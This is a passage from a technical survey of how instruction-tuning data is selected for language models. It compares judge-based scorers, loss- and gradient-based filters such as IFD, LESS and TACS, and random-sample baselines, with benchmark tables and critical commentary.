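| Complexity of B | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 3.45 |
| Quality of both | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 4.34 |

The most likely complexity token is "4" for both instructions, so a scorer that printed one token would give them the same score. A's expected score is almost half a point higher. Deita multiplies the quality and complexity scores, $s = q \times c$, which gives 17.06 for A and 14.97 for B. Multiplication favors pairs that score fairly well on both. A pair with 4 for complexity and 4 for quality gets 16, while one with 6 and 2 gets 12. Deita scores each turn of a conversation and adds the results, so long conversations tend to rank high.

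Deita then sorts the pool by $s$ and works down from the highest score. It compares each pair's embedding with those of the pairs it has already selected, and skips the pair if the nearest one is too close. Say the limit is a cosine similarity of 0.9, where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. Deita selects A if its nearest selected neighbor has a similarity of 0.72, but if B's has 0.93, it skips B and moves on to the next pair, even if that pair has a lower score. It stops when it has selected the budgeted number of pairs, so there is no fixed passing score.

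Liu and colleagues call their closeness measure a distance and write that they keep a pair when it is below 0.9. Taken literally, that rule would keep near-duplicates, so they probably mean similarity. The version in Argilla's distilabel software library keeps a pair when its distance to its nearest neighbor is at or above the threshold, which fits the goal of removing near-duplicates. But it computes the distances before selecting any pairs, so it may drop both copies of a duplicated pair where the original method would keep one.

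### Deita's results by budget

Liu and colleagues trained three pretrained models on 6,000 and 10,000 selected pairs, and on 10,000 random pairs from the same pool. Each cell shows the MT-Bench grade followed by the ordinary AlpacaEval win rate, which favors long answers.

| Pretrained model | Random 10,000 | Deita 6,000 | Deita 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1-13B | 6.03 / 71.5% | 6.46 / 77.1% | 6.60 / 78.0% |
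| LLaMA-2-13B | 5.78 / 65.2% | 6.65 / 80.8% | 6.79 / 81.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.89 / 56.9% | 7.22 / 80.8% | 7.32 / 81.7% |

With 6,000 pairs, Deita already did much better than the larger random sample, and the next 4,000 pairs added little. In an experiment with a wider range of sample sizes, 3,000 selected pairs did about as well on MT-Bench as the whole pool of 300,000. Scores rose and then fell as the sample grew. Liu and colleagues conclude that only a limited share of even a good pool is worth training on.

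The human comparison was closer. Four colleagues of the Deita researchers judged answers to 100 prompts without knowing which model had written them. They preferred the Deita student in 34% of cases and a student trained on 6,000 random pairs in 23%, and rated the rest as ties. On multiple-choice tests, the students trained on 10,000 Deita pairs averaged one to four points above the random students. The largest gain, for LLaMA-1, comes mostly from its MMLU score of 60.6, compared with 47.4 for the random student and about 53 for two other well-known models built on the same LLaMA. This jump is surprising because instruction tuning usually barely affects MMLU scores.

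Part of Deita's advantage over AlpaGasus comes from grading more pairs. ChatGPT was too expensive to run on the whole pool of 300,000 pairs, so Liu and colleagues had it grade 50,000 individually. A student trained on the 6,000 it graded highest for response quality scored 5.61 on MT-Bench. When Deita's quality scorer chose 6,000 from the same 50,000, the student scored 5.85, about the same as with a random sample. When it chose from the whole pool, the student scored 6.19. The ranking made the quality scores better, but on this pool the scorer beat random selection only when it could choose from all the pairs.

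### Correcting a judge's errors

Deita's scorers are trained on ChatGPT's scores, so they reproduce the errors in those scores. Pang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Data Efficiency via Curating LLM-Driven Rating Systems*, tried to estimate such errors and correct some of them. GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct each rated 300,000 pairs from 0 to 5. Llama and Mistral gave a large share of the pairs a 3.

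Their method, DS2, doesn't need any human ratings. It assumes that a pair and its two nearest neighbors in embedding space deserve the same score, so that when the three ratings differ, the judge must have made a mistake. Let $p_t$ be the share of pairs that deserve score $t$, and $T_{ta}$ the probability that the judge gives $a$ to a pair that deserves $t$. Then the ratings $a$, $b$ and $c$ should occur together among neighbors with frequency

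$$P(a, b, c) = \sum_{t} p_t \, T_{ta} \, T_{tb} \, T_{tc}$$

DS2 counts how often each combination occurs in the pool and finds the values of $p$ and $T$ that best fit the counts. A perfect judge would have $T_{tt} = 1$ for every score. GPT-4o-mini's estimated errors were mostly between adjacent scores, while the two smaller models' errors were more frequent and more scattered.

The estimates show how many ratings are wrong but not which ones. Suppose 8% of the pool deserves a 5, and the judge gives a 5 to three quarters of those pairs and to 10% of the pool overall. Then 6% of the pool has a correct 5 and 4% has an incorrect one, so 40% of the 5s are wrong. DS2 replaces the 40% of 5s that agree least with their neighbors' ratings with the score those ratings suggest. It also limits the number of changes, because the neighbors' ratings are so often 3 that the correction would otherwise lower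 good pairs to 3.

Finally, DS2 sorts the pairs by corrected score and, within each score, ranks pairs higher the farther they lie from their neighbors. Pang and colleagues used it to select 10,000 pairs for training LLaMA-3.1-8B and averaged the model's scores on five tests. Training on random samples of the same size gave an average of 57.4, and training on the full pool gave 57.7.

| Judge | High ratings only | DS2, ratings uncorrected | DS2, ratings corrected |
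|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 58.1 | 59.2 | 60.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.1 | 60.2 | 61.4 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 58.7 | 60.7 | 61.1 |

The correction added between 0.4 and 1.2 points. Preferring unusual pairs, which seems to be the main difference between the first two columns, added more. Differences of a point are small here, because a single test can swing the average. When Pang and colleagues selected only 1,000 pairs, the student trained on Llama's choices scored 4.4 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, while the one trained on GPT-4o-mini's choices scored 29.1. Still, the correction raised the average in all eight of the comparisons they report for two student models, including some where they applied it to simplified versions of AlpaGasus and Deita. (Their version of Deita uses the same ratings as DS2 in place of Deita's own scorers.)

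One objection to DS2 is that neighbors need not deserve the same score. "133" and "130" are nearly identical responses to "What is 123 + 10", but only the first is right. Pang and colleagues reply that their ratings also cover rarity and informativeness, which neighbors are more likely to share, and that averaging over the whole pool reduces the effect of exceptions. This is a fair defense of the estimates, but it implies that the method is weakest on correctness. DS2 also can't detect errors that the judge makes consistently. If a judge overrates every response in some style, the neighbors' ratings will agree and DS2 will leave them unchanged.

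### Reward models and a scorer for each task

General judges grade a poem and a proof with much the same prompt. Reward models are an alternative, and some specialize. A reward model learns from preferences, usually people's choices between two responses, and gives any response a numerical score. The selection method CaR trains a small reward model, with 550 million parameters, to rank instruction-response pairs by quality. It also groups the pool into clusters and takes pairs from each to keep the subset varied.

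*Stratified Selective Sampling for Instruction Tuning with Dedicated Scoring Strategy* (Mirza, Weber and Küch, 2025) presents a method called LASER. A lightweight classifier first sorts each instruction into one of seven types, such as math, coding or factual questions. LASER then gives the instruction a quality score specific to its type.

For math, a process reward model grades each step of a solution instead of the whole, and the solution gets the score of its worst step. A solution whose four steps score 0.98, 0.95, 0.20 and 0.97 gets 0.20 rather than the average of 0.78, because one wrong step makes the solution wrong.

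For code, a coding model judges whether the program works and writes an improved version. The score is the share of lines left unchanged, halved if the model judged the original incorrect. For writing tasks and brainstorming, a model lists the constraints in the instruction. A program checks those it can, such as word counts, and a judge model checks the rest. If the response meets $m$ of $n$ constraints, the score is $m \times m/n$. For example, if an instruction asks for a funny blog post of at least 400 words that never uses the word "sleep", a response that meets all three constraints scores 3, and one that misses only the word count scores 1.33. Multiplying by $m$ favors pairs with many constraints.

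Mirza and colleagues also replaced Deita's complexity score, which they found strongly biased toward long texts. They ran 18 tuned models on about 20,000 questions and trained a scorer to predict how badly an average model would do on a question. LASER multiplies this difficulty score by a quality score, as Deita does with complexity. It fixes the share of each task type in advance, which prevents the loss of coding pairs seen in AlpaGasus. Within each type, it groups the pairs into many clusters and takes the best pair from each.

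LASER selected 100,000 pairs from a pool of 707,000, most of it synthetic, to train five pretrained models with 1.7 to 10 billion parameters. Averaged over 13 benchmarks, these models improved more than those trained on random samples, the longest responses, Deita's selection or the whole pool. On a pool deliberately made up almost entirely of two task types, LASER restored the balance, but no method clearly beat random selection.

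The individual scorers are not very accurate. The code scorer was right about 70% of the time on a test set of programs. The constraint scorer's correlation with the correct IFEval results was 0.52 on single answers, but 0.995 when Mirza and colleagues used it to rank whole models, since errors on single answers average out over hundreds of prompts. A filter judges single pairs, so 0.52 is the relevant figure.

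### Facts and self-preference

LASER has no dedicated scorer for factual questions, so it uses Deita's general quality scorer, which can't look anything up. In one example from Pang and colleagues, the question was which part of Donald Trump was injured by a gunshot in 2024, and the response claimed that he had never been shot. GPT-4 rated the pair 5, while a person rated it 1, since the bullet hit his ear. A judge model can catch a false answer if it has learned the relevant facts, but it can give full marks to a clear, polite response that is wrong about an obscure book or something that happened after its training.

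Searching for evidence would help judge models check claims. Mirza and colleagues point to SAFE, which uses a language model and web search to check the claims in a response. It is much cheaper than human checkers but still costs $20 to $40 per 100 responses, or more than $10,000 for a pool the size of Alpaca. Checking is simpler when an instruction-response pair comes with a source text that contains the answer.

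A judge may also be lenient toward text that resembles its own. Mirza and colleagues cite several studies of this bias and suspect that it affected one of their results, in which students trained on each selection, including the random one, got similar grades on MT-Bench. Every selection contained GPT-4 responses, which such judges may reward regardless of the rest of the data. Deita is especially exposed to this bias because ChatGPT wrote much of the pool, rewrote the seed pairs and ranked the rewrites, and its successor GPT-4 graded the students. If OpenAI's models favor the same phrasings, the filter would select them, the student would learn them and the judge would reward them.

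People preferred the AlpaGasus student by 63 to 33 and the Deita student by 34 to 23. Human raters have their own biases, but they don't share a model's bias toward its own style. The Claude 2 experiment also shows that a judge from a different company can pick a useful subset of an OpenAI model's responses. But neither study measured how ChatGPT graded its own responses compared with equally good ones from elsewhere, so it is unknown how much this bias affects these filters.

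### Reading a small model's internal states

A strong judge is expensive to run on a large pool, and small models make poor judges when asked directly for a grade. In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suggest small models often contain the relevant information but don't output it. The researchers look for it in the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers each layer computes as the model processes a text.

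In one study, researchers had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer questions from two sets of math problems and from GPQA. A much larger model, DeepSeek-V3, rated each answer from 1 to 5 on five aspects, such as logic and factual accuracy. The researchers then gave a small model the same questions, answers and rating instructions. For each of its layers, they averaged the hidden states over all tokens, compressed the result and trained simple classifiers to predict DeepSeek-V3's ratings from it. Plain logistic regression worked best, usually with fewer than 100 examples of each rating.

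The classifiers had F1 scores of 80% to 90% at predicting whether DeepSeek-V3 had given at least a 4, and 50% to 60% at predicting the exact rating, where random guessing would score about 20%. (F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases that get flagged.) This is too rough to rank pairs finely but may be enough to drop the worst ones. Li, Zhang and colleagues added up the five yes-or-no predictions for each answer into a score from 0 to 5, then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on the top 10% of answers, the top 20% and so on. The classifiers were built on Qwen3-1.7B, which has a few hundred times fewer parameters than DeepSeek-V3, yet models trained on its selections did about as well as models trained on DeepSeek-V3's. Both mostly beat random selection, though random samples sometimes did as well at middle sizes.

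The experiment covers only one student model, one judge (DeepSeek-V3), and math and science questions. The classifiers learn to reproduce DeepSeek-V3's ratings, so close agreement with it doesn't show that the ratings are right.

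## Can the model being trained show which examples it needs?

A judge model gives a pair the same grade whichever model will train on it, so the grade doesn't measure how well the pair suits a particular student. Other filters run the pairs through the student, or a smaller substitute, and select them by how that model's predictions change. These filters need no ratings, only the losses or gradients that training computes anyway.

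### Loss with and without the instruction

The loss on a response can be high merely because its wording is hard to guess, so Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, tried to correct for this with a score for instruction-following difficulty, or IFD. They compute the average loss on the response $y$ twice, once after the instruction $x$ and once without it, and divide:

$$\text{IFD}_{\text{loss}} = \frac{L(y \mid x)}{L(y)}$$

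Later papers divide the perplexities instead, which amounts to subtracting the losses:

$$\text{IFD}_{\text{perplexity}} = \frac{e^{L(y \mid x)}}{e^{L(y)}} = e^{L(y \mid x) - L(y)}$$

IFD can be computed as a ratio of losses or a ratio of perplexities, and the two versions can rank pairs differently. Two papers that both use IFD may therefore select different pairs from the same pool. Suppose one response has a loss of 2.0 without the instruction and 1.2 with it, and another has losses of 0.6 and 0.3. The second response has a lower ratio of losses (0.50 versus 0.60) but a higher ratio of perplexities (0.74 versus about 0.45).

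A high score means that the instruction did little to help the model predict the response. In either version, a score above 1 means that the response was harder for the model to predict with the instruction than without it. Relevant context should make a text easier to predict, so Li and colleagues assume that the responses in these pairs don't match their instructions, and drop the pairs. The filter then keeps the highest-scoring pairs that remain, usually 5% or 10% of the pool.

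In Alpaca, the examples with the top 5% of IFD scores are mostly open-ended requests, and their most common verb-object pair is "write story". In the bottom 5%, the most common pairs are "rewrite sentence" and "edit sentence". This makes sense because a request to correct a sentence contains nearly all the words of the answer, while a request for a story contains almost none. IFD measures how much the instruction determines the response, which isn't quite the same as difficulty. Stories are also longer than corrected sentences, so some of IFD's effect may come from length.

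Li and colleagues scored the Alpaca and WizardLM pairs with a pretrained model that they had first trained for one epoch on 1,000 pairs from the pool, ten from each of 100 clusters, to give it a basic ability to follow instructions. When they skipped this step, training on the selected 10% of the data still beat training on the full pool, but by a smaller margin.

They then trained LLaMA-7B on the top 5% of Alpaca. Three people compared its answers to 100 instructions with those of the official Alpaca model, and by majority vote preferred the new student's answer on 49 and the official model's on 26. A student trained on 10% of WizardLM had a narrower lead, 37 to 31. With ChatGPT as the judge, students trained on random samples of 5%, 10% and 15% of Alpaca all lost to the official model, and students trained on the examples with the lowest IFD scores did worst. The student trained on the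 top 5% of Alpaca scored 53.9 on ARC, a set of school science questions, compared with 42.7 for the official model, but it scored lower on MMLU, 36.5 compared with 41.7.

### Scoring with a much smaller model

Scoring all of Alpaca with a 7-billion-parameter model took 161 minutes, longer than training on the selected pairs. *Superfiltering* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cut this to 8 minutes by using GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, to compute the IFD scores for a 7-billion-parameter student.

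GPT-2 is far worse than LLaMA2-7B at predicting text, but the two models rank pairs in a similar order. The rank correlation between their IFD scores was 0.68 on Alpaca and 0.80 on WizardLM (1 would mean identical rankings). But only 28% of the pairs in LLaMA2's top 5% of Alpaca, the ones that would be kept, were also in GPT-2's top 5%, compared with 5% expected by chance.

The table shows how well LLaMA2-7B performed after training on different selections from Alpaca. GPT-4 compared each resulting model with one trained on the full pool, using 218 test instructions. A score above 1 means GPT-4 rated the model trained on the selection higher.

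| Selection rule | 5% of pool | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.936 | 0.968 | 0.977 |
| Perplexity from GPT-2 | 0.261 | 0.569 | 0.610 |
| IFD from GPT-2 (124M parameters) | 1.133 | 1.101 | 1.193 |
| IFD from GPT-NEO (1.3B) | 1.096 | 1.197 | 1.156 |
| IFD from LLaMA2-7B, the student itself | 1.303 | 1.330 | 1.294 |

Perplexity alone selects data that is far worse than a random sample, while IFD, which divides by the loss without the instruction, beats the random sample at every budget and with every scoring model. Since text-davinci-003 wrote Alpaca, this is evidence that a filter can help on synthetic data, at least when the teacher is fairly weak.

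The student's own scores worked best, which Li and colleagues attribute to the match between the scoring model and the student. But LLaMA2-7B is also by far the strongest scorer in the table, and they did not test an equally strong model from another family, so its strength could explain the result instead. If the match matters, developers should score the pool again for every new student, whereas if strength matters, they could reuse one good set of scores for all of them.

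The gain was smaller on Alpaca-GPT4, which has better responses than the original Alpaca. Three people compared the two students' answers to 100 instructions. They preferred the student trained on the 5% of examples GPT-2 selected on 49 instructions, and the student trained on the full data on 46. With the original Alpaca, the figures were 50 and 32.

### Pairs that help as worked examples

IFD measures how a model responds to one pair in isolation, while in-context influence measures whether seeing that pair helps the model with other tasks. Ideally, we would train a copy of the model on each pair and see what improved, but that would take tens of thousands of training runs. Putting the pair into the prompt as a worked example takes less computation. Some theoretical work suggests that a model processes examples in its prompt in a way that resembles a small training update, though only approximately.

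Li, Hui and colleagues (2023), in *One-Shot Learning as Instruction Data Prospector for Large Language Models*, call their version of this method NUGGETS. They draw 1,000 tasks at random from Alpaca and measure how much probability the student gives to the correct answer of each. Then they put a candidate pair at the start of the prompt and measure again. The candidate's "golden score" is the share of the $m$ tasks on which it raised that probability:

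$$\text{GS}(z) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}\left[s_j(z) > s_j\right]$$

$s_j$ is the average log-probability of the correct answer to task $j$ without an example, and $s_j(z)$ is the same quantity with the pair $z$ in the prompt. $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. A pair that helps on 850 tasks out of 1,000 scores 0.85, no matter how much it helps on each.

LLaMA-7B's win rate on AlpacaEval was 25.4% after training on all of Alpaca, 32.5% after training on the 7,525 pairs with golden scores above 0.8, and 28.2% after training on only the 619 pairs above 0.85. Li and colleagues did not train on random samples of the same sizes, so it is unclear how much selecting by golden score helped. The model trained on the 7,525 pairs also wrote answers about 30% longer than the model trained on all of Alpaca, and the ordinary AlpacaEval win rate favors longer answers.

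The scores depend heavily on the model. Of the same Alpaca pairs, 619 scored above 0.85 for LLaMA, 2,411 for LLaMA2 and 23,147 for Mistral, so a threshold that suits one model can be useless for another. *Small Language Model as Data Prospector for Large Language Model* (2024) estimates that scoring Alpaca takes about 52 million runs of the model, and proposes a version of NUGGETS that needs less compute. Li and colleagues had already reduced the compute by using 100 tasks from different clusters in place of 1,000 random ones. Their best win rate was then 34.3%, slightly higher than before.

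### Weighted in-context influence

The filter that Han and Huang proposed in April 2026 replaces the fixed tasks with a few related ones for each candidate. It finds the candidate's nearest neighbors in the pool, sorts them into clusters, and takes from each cluster the instruction that Deita's scorer rates most complex. These probe pairs form the set $B$. The influence of candidate $a$ on a probe $b$ is the drop in the probe's IFD when $a$ is in the prompt:

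$$\text{ICI}_{a \to b} = \text{IFD}(y_b \mid x_b) - \text{IFD}(y_b \mid a, x_b)$$

The final score averages these drops, giving more weight to probes that are less similar to the candidate:

$$\text{wICI}(a) = \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{b \in B} \frac{1 - \cos(a, b)}{2} \, \text{ICI}_{a \to b}$$

Here $\cos(a, b)$ is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the two instructions. Suppose a candidate has a similarity of 0.8 to one probe and 0.4 to another, and lowers the first probe's IFD from 0.60 to 0.50 and the second's from 0.70 to 0.65. The weights are 0.1 and 0.3, so the probes contribute 0.010 and 0.015, and the score is their average, 0.0125. The smaller drop contributes more because it occurred on a less similar task. The filter then selects from the top of the ranking and skips near-duplicates, as Deita does.

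Han and Huang compared several filters at a budget of 10%, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. Each score again compares a student trained on the filtered data with one trained on the full pool. The IFD row uses Superfiltering, and the last row is the new method without the step that skips similar pairs.

| Filter | Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca-GPT4 | Mistral 7B, Alpaca-GPT4 | Llama 3.1 8B, WizardLM | Mistral 7B, WizardLM |
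|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFD | 1.198 | 1.248 | 1.186 | 1.294 |
| Deita | 1.076 | 1.099 | 1.114 | 1.140 |
| NUGGETS | 1.133 | 1.201 | 1.133 | 1.249 |
| SelectIT | 1.146 | 1.227 | 1.176 | 1.281 |
| Weighted influence | 1.215 | 1.261 | 1.169 | 1.308 |
| Weighted influence, similar pairs allowed | 1.155 | 1.198 | 1.154 | 1.239 |

Weighted influence came first in three of the four columns, but its lead over IFD was at most 0.017. The test sets hold about a thousand instructions, so a lead of 0.017 is a net difference of about 17 answers, which could be chance. Without the step that skips similar pairs, weighted influence scored below IFD in all four columns. Its small advantage seems to come at least as much from the variety of the selected pairs as from their influence.

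On WizardLM, the top 10% of pairs by IFD and the top 10% by unweighted influence had 14.4% of their pairs in common, not much more than on Alpaca-GPT4. Over the whole pool, the rank correlations between difficulty and influence were positive, at 0.39 and 0.26, although the abstract describes the two as negatively correlated. So hard pairs are somewhat more likely than easy ones to help with other tasks, but the very hardest are rarely among the most helpful.

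The two filters preferred very different examples, yet their students did about equally well. Difficulty and influence may be separate qualities that help about equally, or almost any tenth of these pools might have done as well. Only the medical experiment included random samples for comparison. There, weighted influence beat random samples in all six combinations of two students and three tests, by 2.5 to 19.7 points, and beat the full pool in three of the six.

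### Pairs that a similar example doesn't help

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning*, also put examples into the prompt, but they keep the pairs on which examples fail to help. For each pair they find the most similar other pair in the pool, $C$, and compute the "model instruction weakness value":

$$\text{MIWV} = L(y \mid x, C) - L(y \mid x)$$

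The filter keeps the pairs whose loss rises most when the model sees $C$. Jiang and colleagues reason that if a closely related example doesn't help, the model lacks the ability that the pair requires and should train on that pair. But the loss may also rise because the pool contains nothing similar, so that $C$ is irrelevant and distracts the model. MIWV may therefore partly measure rarity. Jiang and colleagues welcome this effect because it makes the selection more diverse. The top MIWV pairs were spread evenly over the topics in Alpaca, while the top IFD pairs were concentrated in certain areas.

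LLaMA2-7B scored 1.127 against the full-data model after training on the top 1% of Alpaca as ranked by MIWV (520 pairs), and 1.248 after training on the top 15%. In separate tests with the original LLaMA-7B, training on random samples of 1% to 15% always gave worse results than training on the full pool, so MIWV's gains don't come only from using less data.

Its advantage over IFD is less certain. Jiang and colleagues list scores of 0.853, 0.761 and 0.927 for IFD at budgets of 5%, 10% and 15%, which would make IFD worse than no filter. The same three numbers appear in the Superfiltering paper, where they compare students trained on GPT-2's selections with students trained on LLaMA2's own, and a score below 1 means that selecting with LLaMA2's IFD scores worked better. Jiang and colleagues seem to have used the numbers for the wrong comparison.

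### Gradients toward a known task

None of the filters so far depends on what the student will be used for. A developer who wants a model for one task, and has a few examples of it, can ask specifically which pairs in the pool would most reduce the loss on those examples.

Gradients give an approximate answer. The gradient of a loss is a list of numbers, one for each weight in the model, showing how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. A training step moves the weights a small distance in the opposite direction. If $g(z)$ is the gradient for a pair $z$ in the pool, $g(z')$ the gradient for a target example $z'$, and $\eta$ the learning rate, then one step on $z$ lowers the loss on $z'$ by about

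$$\eta \, \langle g(z'), g(z) \rangle$$

The brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. For example, suppose a model has two weights, the learning rate is 0.01, and the target example's gradient is (3, 1). A pair with gradient (2, 2) gives a product of 8, so a step on it lowers the target loss by about 0.08. A pair with gradient (−1, 2) gives −1, so a step on it raises the target loss by about 0.01.

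Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, made this practical for large models. They first train the model for four epochs on a random 5% of the pool, saving a copy after each epoch. For each copy, they compute the gradient of every pair in the pool, adjust it for how the standard optimizer takes its steps, and compress it into a list of 8,192 numbers. They compare only the gradients' directions, because short responses have larger gradients and would otherwise dominate the selection. They sum the similarities across the four copies and keep the 5% of pairs with the highest totals.

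The method depended on the initial training. With gradients from the raw pretrained model, the selected data gave an average test score of 46.2, compared with 46.0 for random data and 49.3 for the full method.

The pool had about 270,000 pairs, mostly older datasets converted into instructions, along with conversations and answers that people had written. The targets were MMLU, BBH and TyDiQA, a test in which the model reads a passage in one of nine languages and extracts the answer to a question. For TyDiQA, LESS had nine target examples, one per language. Across three students and three tests, training on LESS's selections beat the average from training on three random samples in all nine cases, by 0.6 to 3.7 points. It beat training on the full pool in five.

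For one target example in Bengali, which required the model to answer a question from a passage, LESS's top choice was an English pair that required the same skill. A search for similar text, based on word frequency, returned other Bengali pairs with unrelated tasks, such as filling in missing words.

A different model can compute the gradients for the student. Selections made with LLaMA-2-7B worked about as well for LLaMA-2-13B and Mistral-7B as selections made with those models, and on TyDiQA they worked better. For IFD, by contrast, the student's own scores did best. When the task is known, what a pair teaches may matter more than which model learns it. LESS still takes a lot of compute. Calculating gradients for the whole pool took 48 hours on one high-end GPU. It also doesn't account for repetition, so duplicates of a high-scoring pair score just as high.

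### Reversing the direction

The dot product of two gradients is the same in either order. So if a training step on a candidate pair would lower the loss on the target examples, a step on the target examples should lower the loss on that pair by about as much. Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2025) use this symmetry in *Train on Validation (ToV)* to avoid computing a gradient for every pair. They measure the model's loss on each candidate pair, tune the model briefly on the target examples, measure again, and select the pairs whose predictions changed most for training.

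Jain and colleagues used a general instruction dataset as the target, either SlimOrca, which contains GPT-4's answers to older tasks, or Alpaca-GPT4. The pool was drawn from these and the original Alpaca, so all of it was synthetic. They trained Llama-3-8B on up to 8,192 pairs, half selected by score and half at random, and averaged ten runs. ToV gave a lower loss on unseen target examples than random selection in all five setups. It also beat LESS in four, while LESS did slightly better in the fifth. When the pool came entirely from the target dataset, the improvement over random selection was small, so some of ToV's gain in the mixed pools may come from selecting pairs that resemble the target's source. The experiments measured loss, which doesn't always track the quality of a tuned model's answers.

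LESS and ToV both begin by training on a random part of the pool, and Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Let the Target Select for Itself* that it matters a great deal which part is used. They ran LESS with six different initial samples and compared the top 500 pairs selected each time. Any two selections shared between 7% and 67% of their pairs, and the models trained on them scored from 57.4 to 62.6 on TyDiQA.

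Their own method, TACS, trains the model only on the target examples, so it doesn't need an initial sample of the pool. It saves the model after an early pass ($\theta_1$) and at the end ($\theta_T$), and scores each pool pair $z$ by the proportion of its loss that disappeared in between:

$$s(z) = \frac{\ell(\theta_1; z) - \ell(\theta_T; z)}{\ell(\theta_1; z)}$$

The score is the fraction by which a pair's loss falls, so a drop from 1.5 to 1.2 scores 0.20 and a drop from 0.5 to 0.35 scores 0.30. Starting from $\theta_1$ rather than the original model is meant to leave out the improvement in format that any tuning brings. To avoid overfitting the few target examples, Yang and colleagues choose how long to train by checking whether the training carries over to held-out target examples.

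The method was tested on Llama-3.2-3B with four data pools. Most of the answers in these pools came from older datasets or people. COT contains reasoning tasks, and Oasst1 contains conversations written by volunteers. The table gives averages over three training runs for the selected data and for the random data.

| Test (pool) | Untrained | Random | LESS | ToV | TACS | Full pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
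| MMLU (average) | 56.22 | 55.72 | 55.69 | 54.93 | 56.08 | 54.42 |
| BBH (average) | 48.61 | 47.40 | 47.55 | 47.86 | 47.85 | 47.34 |
| TyDiQA (average) | 42.00 | 48.07 | 59.69 | 57.45 | 60.89 | 51.97 |
| TyDiQA (COT) | 42.00 | 51.43 | 62.63 | 55.56 | 62.12 | 47.45 |
| TyDiQA (Dolly) | 42.00 | 50.60 | 61.10 | 60.15 | 63.21 | 56.95 |
| TyDiQA (FLAN V2) | 42.00 | 57.47 | 59.46 | 58.59 | 59.33 | 62.38 |
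| TyDiQA (Oasst1) | 42.00 | 32.78 | 55.58 | 55.52 | 58.92 | 41.09 |

On TyDiQA, TACS beat random selection by almost 13 points on average and the full pool by almost 9. It beat random selection by 0.4 points on MMLU and by about the same on BBH. On MMLU and BBH, the untuned model scored higher than the average for every method, so filtering could at best reduce the drop in score from tuning.

Selection probably helps so much on TyDiQA because the benchmark calls for a short answer copied from a passage, a format that a model can learn quickly from suitable examples. Conversations teach the opposite, and training on random pairs from Oasst1 lowered the score below that of the untrained model, but TACS still found the useful pairs in that dataset. In FLAN V2, which already has many short-answer tasks, selection scored less than 2 points higher than a random sample, and training on the full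 pool did best.

### One task or general helpfulness

Unlike IFD and in-context influence, LESS, ToV and TACS use examples of the tasks the student will have to do. These examples let a filter leave out good but irrelevant pairs, which can help a lot when such pairs make up most of the pool.

General helpfulness doesn't give as clear a direction for choosing examples. In Han and Huang's tests with Llama 3.1 8B on Alpaca-GPT4, IFD had the highest AlpacaEval win rate of all the filters (7.6%) but the lowest BBH score (35.5), while Deita had the lowest win rate (5.3%) and the highest BBH score (40.9). Each filter moves the student toward a different kind of ability, so neither is simply better. The gains from filtering for general use are also harder to reproduce. When Xia, Yu and colleagues tried IFD and LESS on much larger pools, both struggled to beat random selection.

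To select for helpfulness, a developer could collect a few hundred varied requests with good answers and use them as the target for TACS or ToV. The selection would depend on that collection, including its gaps and biases, as Yang and colleagues warn. If one model had written all the answers, the filter might select for that model's style as much as for helpfulness.

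## Do selected subsets beat a random sample of the same size?

The people who proposed the filters described so far also chose the pools, budgets and benchmarks for testing them. In October 2024, two independent teams each re-ran several well-known filters under a single setup and compared the results with those from random samples.

### Four filters on four pools

In *Chasing Random*, Diddee and Ippolito (2024) tested AlpaGasus, Deita, IFD, and a rule that keeps the pairs with the longest responses. They trained LLaMA-7B for three epochs on 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 pairs from one of four pools: Dolly, which people wrote; Alpaca, which was generated by a language model; Evol, 196,000 model-written pairs from a version of WizardLM in which ChatGPT rewrote simple instructions into harder ones; and 88,000 pairs from FLAN, with at most 50 from each task.

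For each pool and budget, they trained students on three random samples. They also drew a "strict random" sample from the pairs that none of the four filters had put in its top 10,000.

On AlpacaEval, a judge compared answers to 300 prompts from students trained on each filtered subset with answers from a student trained on a random sample, controlling for length. Only Deita consistently beat random selection, and its lead shrank when the subsets grew from 5,000 to 10,000 pairs. The other filters won in some settings and lost in others. On Dolly, IFD was the best filter with 5,000 pairs and the worst with 10,000, so a developer who picked a filter in a small trial could end up with the worst one for the full run. Trials with LoRA, which takes less compute because it trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, didn't help either. Diddee and Ippolito repeated their experiments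 with LoRA and found that the results did not correlate with those of full training.

The benchmarks disagreed about which filter was best, and even about whether filtering helped:

- On MMLU, random samples did clearly worse than every filter. On the average of seven multiple-choice tasks they were competitive, especially at larger budgets.
- On IFEval, random samples were competitive too. The filtered students' IFEval scores barely correlated with their AlpacaEval win rates at 1,000 pairs, and at 10,000 the correlation was close to negative.
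- On LLMBar, where the model must recognize which of two responses follows an instruction, training on the full pool beat every subset. But all the scores were below about 30%, and guessing would give 50%, so the students probably often failed to give a usable answer.

Students trained on strict random samples, drawn only from pairs that none of the four filters selected, did worse than the filtered students in most tests. These pairs seem to be worse than average, though it's less clear why. The filters may detect poor pairs, but one of them selects the longest responses, so the remaining pairs are also short and contain less text to train on. An ordinary random sample is much harder to beat because it includes many pairs that the filters would select.

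### Pairs written by people and by models

Few experiments run the same filters on both human and synthetic pools. Deita beat random selection on AlpacaEval with both kinds of pool, but the other filters show no clear pattern. The table gives MMLU accuracy after training on 1,000 pairs in one of Diddee and Ippolito's training configurations.

| Filter | Dolly (people) | Alpaca (models) | Evol (models) |
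|---|---|---|---|
| AlpaGasus | 35.2 | 35.1 | 34.8 |
| Longest responses | 34.8 | 35.3 | 35.2 |
| IFD | 34.8 | 34.6 | 35.4 |

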